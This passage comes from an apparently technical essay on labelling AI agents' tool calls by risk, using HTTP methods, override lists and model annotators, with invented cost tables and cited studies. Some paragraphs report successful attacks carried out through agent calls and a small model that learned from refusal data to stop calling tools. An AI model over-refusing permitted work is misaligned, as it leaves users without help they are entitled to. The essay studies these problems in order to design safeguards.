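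*Comprehensively identifying Long Covid articles with human-in-the-loop machine learning* (2022) describes a version that needs only three rules. Let *a*₁ be the accuracy of rule 1, and let *c*₁ = 2*a*₁ − 1, which is 1 for a perfect rule and 0 for a coin toss. If rules 1 and 2 agree on a share *r*₁₂ of the calls, let *m*₁₂ = 2*r*₁₂ − 1. Suppose the rules make their mistakes independently and each is equally accurate on harmless and consequential calls. Then *m*₁₂ = *c*₁*c*₂, and likewise for the other pairs, so

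*c*₁² = *m*₁₂ × *m*₁₃ / *m*₂₃.

If rules 1 and 2 agree on 74% of calls, 1 and 3 on 66%, and 2 and 3 on 62%, then *c*₁² = 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64. So *c*₁ = 0.8, and rule 1 is 90% accurate.

Risk labels often break the independence assumption because one label may be a copy of another. For example, rmcp-openapi computes its read-only hint from the HTTP method. If someone enters the method and the hint as two rules, the rules always agree, so *m*₁₂ = 1 and *m*₁₃ = *m*₂₃. The formula then gives both rules an accuracy of 100%, however often they are wrong. Ratner and colleagues let developers declare that two rules are similar, or that one rule fixes another's mistakes, which suits a list of known exceptions.

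### Recent work on tool calls

Data programming is still in use. *DALL* (2026), for example, combines it with language models. But little recent work uses rules to label agents' tool calls, and none of it appears to use HTTP methods or cloud access levels. *AgentArmor* (2025) describes fixed rules that label tools from their descriptions, partly by whether they read or write, but its purpose is to block prompt injection as the agent runs.

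The closest example is *SafetyDrift* (Dhodapkar and Pishori, 2026), which collected 357 agent runs with 2,947 steps in a simulated environment. Fixed rules based on the tool's name and the sensitivity of the files labelled 85% of the steps, and a language model labelled the rest. Dhodapkar and Pishori used the labels to build a statistical model that predicts whether a run is heading for a safety violation. On test runs, the model detected 94.7% of the violations and raised false alarms on 11.8% of the safe runs.

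This result is weaker than it looks because the same labelling process decided which test runs counted as violations. It shows the model can predict the labels, but the labels could be wrong. Dhodapkar and Pishori acknowledge that their classifier can't check, for example, whether the agent removed private data from an email before sending it. All 100 runs in their research and communication category counted as violations.

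### What the errors cost: 10,000 invented calls

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a company logs 7,000 GETs and 3,000 other calls. It labels every GET harmless and every other call consequential, but 2% of the GETs and only 60% of the other calls are actually consequential.

| | Actually consequential | Actually harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| GET, labelled harmless | 140 | 6,860 | 7,000 |
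| Other methods, labelled consequential | 1,800 | 1,200 | 3,000 |
| Total | 1,940 | 8,060 | 10,000 |

The rule produces 140 false-safe labels and 1,200 false-alarm labels. It identifies 1,800 of the 1,940 consequential calls, so its recall is 92.8%. Its precision, the share of "consequential" labels that are right, is 60%. It labels 86.6% of calls correctly, but labelling every call harmless would be right for 80.6%.

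Whether the rule is worth using depends on how much worse a false-safe label is than a false alarm. This table counts each false alarm as one unit of cost:

| Cost of one false-safe label | Label by method | Label everything harmless | Label everything consequential |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,340 | 1,940 | 8,060 |
| 10 | 2,600 | 19,400 | 8,060 |
| 49 | 8,060 | 95,060 | 8,060 |
| 100 | 15,200 | 194,000 | 8,060 |

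The method rule is the best of the three if missing a consequential call is at most 49 times as bad as showing an unnecessary prompt, because there are 49 harmless GETs for each consequential one. Above that ratio, asking about every call would be better. Some calls could plausibly exceed it. If answering a prompt takes ten seconds, the 30-hour outage at PocketOS lasted as long as answering 10,800 prompts. But users who were asked about every call would soon ignore the prompts, so when a missed call could do that much harm, it is better to find the 140 exceptions.

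*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) tested a similar read/write rule on recorded runs from two agent benchmarks. In 29 runs, an attack had succeeded and the call that carried it out could be identified. The rule, which asked before writes, would have asked before 18 of those calls. A second system also checked web requests made after the agent had read data, since such requests can leak that data, and would have asked before all 29. Across 1,209 runs without an attack, the second system would have asked 1,904 times, compared with 1,895 for the simpler rule. All the runs used one model and the 29 were a selected group, but the result suggests that a narrow exception can fix false-safe labels without many more prompts.

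False alarms can do more damage in training than this suggests. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (Kovalenko and Redchych, 2026) reports that refusals in public training data taught a small model not to call tools. The model's accuracy on part of a standard tool-calling test fell from 88.0% to 31.4%, and filtering out the refusals raised it to 84.8%. Asking for permission is milder than refusing, but 1,200 examples of needless questions could teach a similar habit.

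### Why correcting for random errors doesn't work

If labels are wrong at random, a developer can correct for the errors in training. The correction uses a matrix of flip rates, which gives the chance of each label for each true class. In the invented log, the matrix is:

| | Labelled harmless | Labelled consequential |
|---|---|---|
| Actually harmless | 85.1% | 14.9% |
| Actually consequential | 7.2% | 92.8% |

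Let *q* be the true share of consequential calls in some group and *p* the share labelled consequential. Then *p* = 0.149(1 − *q*) + 0.928*q*, which gives

*q* = (*p* − 0.149) / 0.779.

For the whole log, *p* is 30%, so *q* is 19.4%, which is correct. But a model has to classify individual calls. Every `POST /orders/search` in the log is labelled "consequential", so for that endpoint *p* is 100% and *q* is 109%. Capping *q* at 100% still makes every search consequential. For any GET endpoint, *p* is 0 and *q* is −19%, or 0 after capping. The correction therefore leaves every call's label unchanged.

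The correction fails because it assumes that all harmless calls have the same 14.9% chance of a wrong label, when the label is always wrong for the search and never wrong for listing orders. Ratner and colleagues' theory similarly requires that, once the rules' votes are known, nothing else about the example helps to predict its true class. That condition isn't met here, because the word "search" in the path helps to predict the class.

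Using probabilities as labels has the same limitation. A developer could train the model to give every GET a 2% chance of being consequential and every other call 60%. These probabilities fairly summarize what can be inferred from the method alone, but they give the same score to a POST that searches for an order and a POST that places one.

However, the pattern makes errors easier to fix by hand. Suppose 900 of the 1,200 false alarms come from ten search endpoints, and 100 of the 140 false-safe labels come from three badly designed GETs. Correcting the labels for those 13 endpoints would leave 300 false alarms and 40 false-safe labels, raising recall to 97.9% and precision to 86.4%. It therefore makes sense to review endpoints rather than individual calls, starting with the busiest.

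### From an inherited label to a usable one

A labeller can correct inherited labels in four steps:

1. **Start with the inherited label.** Record which convention it came from. If there is no method or access level to go by, leave the label blank.
2. **Apply an override list.** This contains known exceptions, such as searches sent by POST and reads that return credentials.
3. **Check the arguments.** Look for details that change the stakes, such as a setting that makes a file public or a recipient outside the company.
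4. **Abstain if the label is still in doubt.** Send the call to a person or a model annotator, along with the steps that came before it.

The override list may need to be long. Waghmare and Sufi converted MCP hints into five classes of reversibility and compared them with their own labels. The two differed for 118 of 481 tools, and the hints gave the more serious class for 85 and the less serious one for 33. Their own labels are drafts, so a difference doesn't show that the hint was wrong. A language model can suggest entries for the override list, but somebody should check them before they are used. Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *POLAR*, use a handwritten list of how to undo each action, and their system doesn't use entries drafted by a model until they have been approved.

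An argument check needs more evidence to lower a label than to raise one. Waghmare and Sufi recommend lowering a label only when the call matches a narrow form known to be harmless, not just because it contains no alarming words. A database command that starts with SELECT normally reads data, but it can also run a function that changes something. Younesi is also cautious about MCP hints and combines them with a local list of approved tools.

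The clearest reason to abstain is a conflict between two signs of risk. The labelling guide in *AgentTrust* (2026) covers whether an action is reversible, how far its effects reach and whether it involves credentials. Under this guide, for example, an action that is easy to undo but affects systems outside the project goes to review.

Here are the four steps applied to six calls:

| Call | Inherited label | Override list | Arguments | Result |
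|---|---|---|---|---|
| `GET /orders` | Harmless | No entry | Nothing unusual | Harmless |
| `POST /orders/search` | Consequential | Only reads data | Nothing unusual | Harmless |
| `GET /claims/81/approve` | Harmless | Approves the claim when opened | Nothing that lowers the risk | Consequential |
| GetParameter for `/prod/db-password` | Harmless (Read) | May return credentials | The name suggests a password | Consequential |
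| PutObject with `--acl public-read` | Consequential (Write) | No entry | Makes the file public | Consequential, as a change of access |
| DeleteObjects on `old-logs` | Consequential (Write) | No entry | File names don't show whether copies exist | Abstain: a person checks the bucket |

The inherited label was wrong for the search, the approval link and the password. These calls were chosen to show exceptions, so an ordinary log should contain a much smaller share of errors. The dataset should also keep the reason for each label, because a model trained only on the label "consequential" might wrongly treat reading the password as an action that changes something.

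If nobody can decide how to label a call, the labeller should leave it out of the training data. A safeguard on a running agent needs a different default. Waghmare and Sufi's classifier puts any call it doesn't recognise in the most serious class, which is sensible when the alternative is to run the call unchecked. But training on labels assigned this way would teach the model that unfamiliar tools are dangerous.

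Annotators should also label individual steps. In *Beyond Task Completion* (2026), one forbidden event makes the whole run "unsafe". Using that label as the risk label for each step would mark every harmless read before the event as dangerous. *DreamGuard* (2026) instead marks the first step that would cause a concrete hazard, excluding steps that merely look unsafe. A language model suggests the step and two people review it. Tests that depend on timing leave out runs whose records don't clearly show where the hazard began.

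### How to stop a model learning "POST means ask"

Even if every label is correct, a model can learn a shortcut. In the invented log, the method alone predicts the correct label for 86.6% of calls, so a model can do well in training by asking before every POST, whatever the call does.

In *Spurious Tool Use* (2026), agents learned to choose tools based on superficial cues in the prompt. The effect largely disappeared when the cue matched the task less than about 80% of the time. The experiments were small and controlled, and they tested a different decision, so the threshold may not apply here, but 86.6% is high enough to be a concern.

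Tool names can become shortcuts too. In *Shortcut Sensitivity in Agent-Safety Evaluations*, Demirkiran and Ernstberger (2026) tested a lookup table that stored the most common safety label for each tool name. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.901 when the training and test data covered the same domains, but fell to 0.495 on a domain absent from the training data. Kovalenko and Redchych saw a related problem in models that had learned to ask before destructive actions. The models tied this behaviour to particular tool names and lost much of it with new tools.

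One remedy is to include pairs of calls that share a method but differ in their stakes:

| Method | Low stakes | High stakes |
|---|---|---|
| GET | List orders | Open a link that approves an expense claim |
| POST | Search orders | Place an order |
| POST | Bulk-delete temporary files | Bulk-delete the only backup |
| DELETE | Remove a draft the agent has just made | Permanently delete a customer's message |

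*SAFETY SENTRY* (Chen, Hu and Wang, 2026) provides some evidence that examples like these help. The researchers trained a small model to decide whether an agent should act, ask or refuse. Some training examples included a profile of the user, which could change the right answer for the same call. For instance, a cautious user might want to approve a routine edit. When the researchers removed these examples and retrained the model, its accuracy fell from 87.5% to 74.3% on test cases with a profile, but only from 91.9% to 90.2% on cases without one. The model needed examples in which the profile mattered in order to learn to use it, and the same may be true of a call's arguments.

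Developers can also hide the HTTP method in some training examples, so that the model has to use the path, the arguments and the tool's description. This makes leftover labelling errors less harmful. Suppose a search by POST is labelled "consequential" and a similar search by GET is labelled "harmless". If the method is visible, the model can learn to predict the label from it. Hiding the method makes the two examples contradict each other, so the model learns neither label as strongly. Developers should still leave the method visible in other examples, because it is useful evidence and the agent will normally see it.

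Hiding the method may not be enough if the model has only seen calls in one format. In *ToolRosetta* (2026), Demirkiran and Ernstberger rewrote tool calls as shell commands without changing what they did. Four of five specialised safety models then wrongly blocked a larger share of harmless actions on one benchmark, an increase of 21 to 47 percentage points. The error rates of the leading general models changed by at most 3.4 points. Converting the commands back into the original format removed the problem. A training set for agents that use `curl` should therefore include calls written as `curl` commands, or the developer should convert such commands before a model judges them.

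A developer could also show the model a tool's declared effects. *Mind the GAP* (2026) proposes adding reversibility to tool definitions and notes that models would need training to use it. Kovalenko and Redchych added effects to the tool descriptions, but this only slightly improved the model's habit of asking when tools were unfamiliar.

To find out whether a model has learned the shortcut, the developer needs a test set made only of exceptions, such as harmless POSTs and consequential GETs. A model that relies entirely on the method would score 86.6% on a random sample of the invented log but 0% on the exceptions. People should check the labels in this test set, because a model that had copied every error in the inherited labels would get a perfect score if the test used them uncorrected. Keeping some services out of training also helps, since a model that has memorised endpoint names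 will do badly on them.

### Why not have models label everything?

There is a fairly strong case for skipping inherited labels and having a language model label actions directly. The model can use a call's arguments and the earlier steps to distinguish a search from an order, without an override list. *AgentHER* (Ding, 2026) used language models to relabel 3,000 agent runs for $2.98 in about 26 minutes. Judging risk might cost more than that task, which was to identify the goal a failed run had actually achieved. But at about a tenth of a cent per run, saving money on model calls is a poor reason to use HTTP methods.

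Chen and colleagues' dataset shows that this approach can work. Two language models labelled each step, and the researchers settled disagreements and checked the whole test set, where human agreement reached 92%. The small model they trained on this data asked in 5.1% of the cases where it should have acted, and acted without asking in 5.0% of the cases where it should have asked.

People still have to check the labels, though, and models seem to need the most help with the judgements that inherited labels also lack, such as how sensitive an operation is. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared a model's labels for 80 tools with human ones. Cohen's kappa (1 is perfect agreement, 0 is no better than chance) was 0.89 for whether a tool reads, writes or executes something, but 0.77 for how sensitive the operation is. The weak human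 agreement with Li and colleagues' risk levels also suggests that models need the most help with such judgements.

Models can also be inconsistent. In Demirkiran and Ernstberger's study of shortcuts, replacing tool names with meaningless ones made Claude Haiku 4.5 block 11.5 percentage points more actions, although the descriptions and arguments stayed the same. For GPT-5.6 Luna, the change was only 1.0 point. A fixed rule always gives the same call the same label. If a label is wrong, a developer can trace it to the entry that caused it and correct every affected call. Ji and colleagues value fixed labels because they make a system's decisions predictable and easy to audit.

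But a rule can give wrong labels even when software applies it consistently. Waghmare and Sufi's software passed all 738 checks of whether it applied its rules correctly, yet a reviewer working with AI suggestions agreed with only 75 of 148 underlying labels. The reviewer was one of the two researchers, so the review wasn't independent.

A developer who can afford model annotators should probably use them for every call and keep the inherited labels as a check. Where the two labels differ, a person can look at the endpoint and add an override if needed. In the invented log, a perfect annotator's labels would differ from the method rule's on 1,340 calls, many of them from the same few endpoints. The person should also review a random sample of the calls where the labels match, since the model may also have learned to treat GET requests as harmless.
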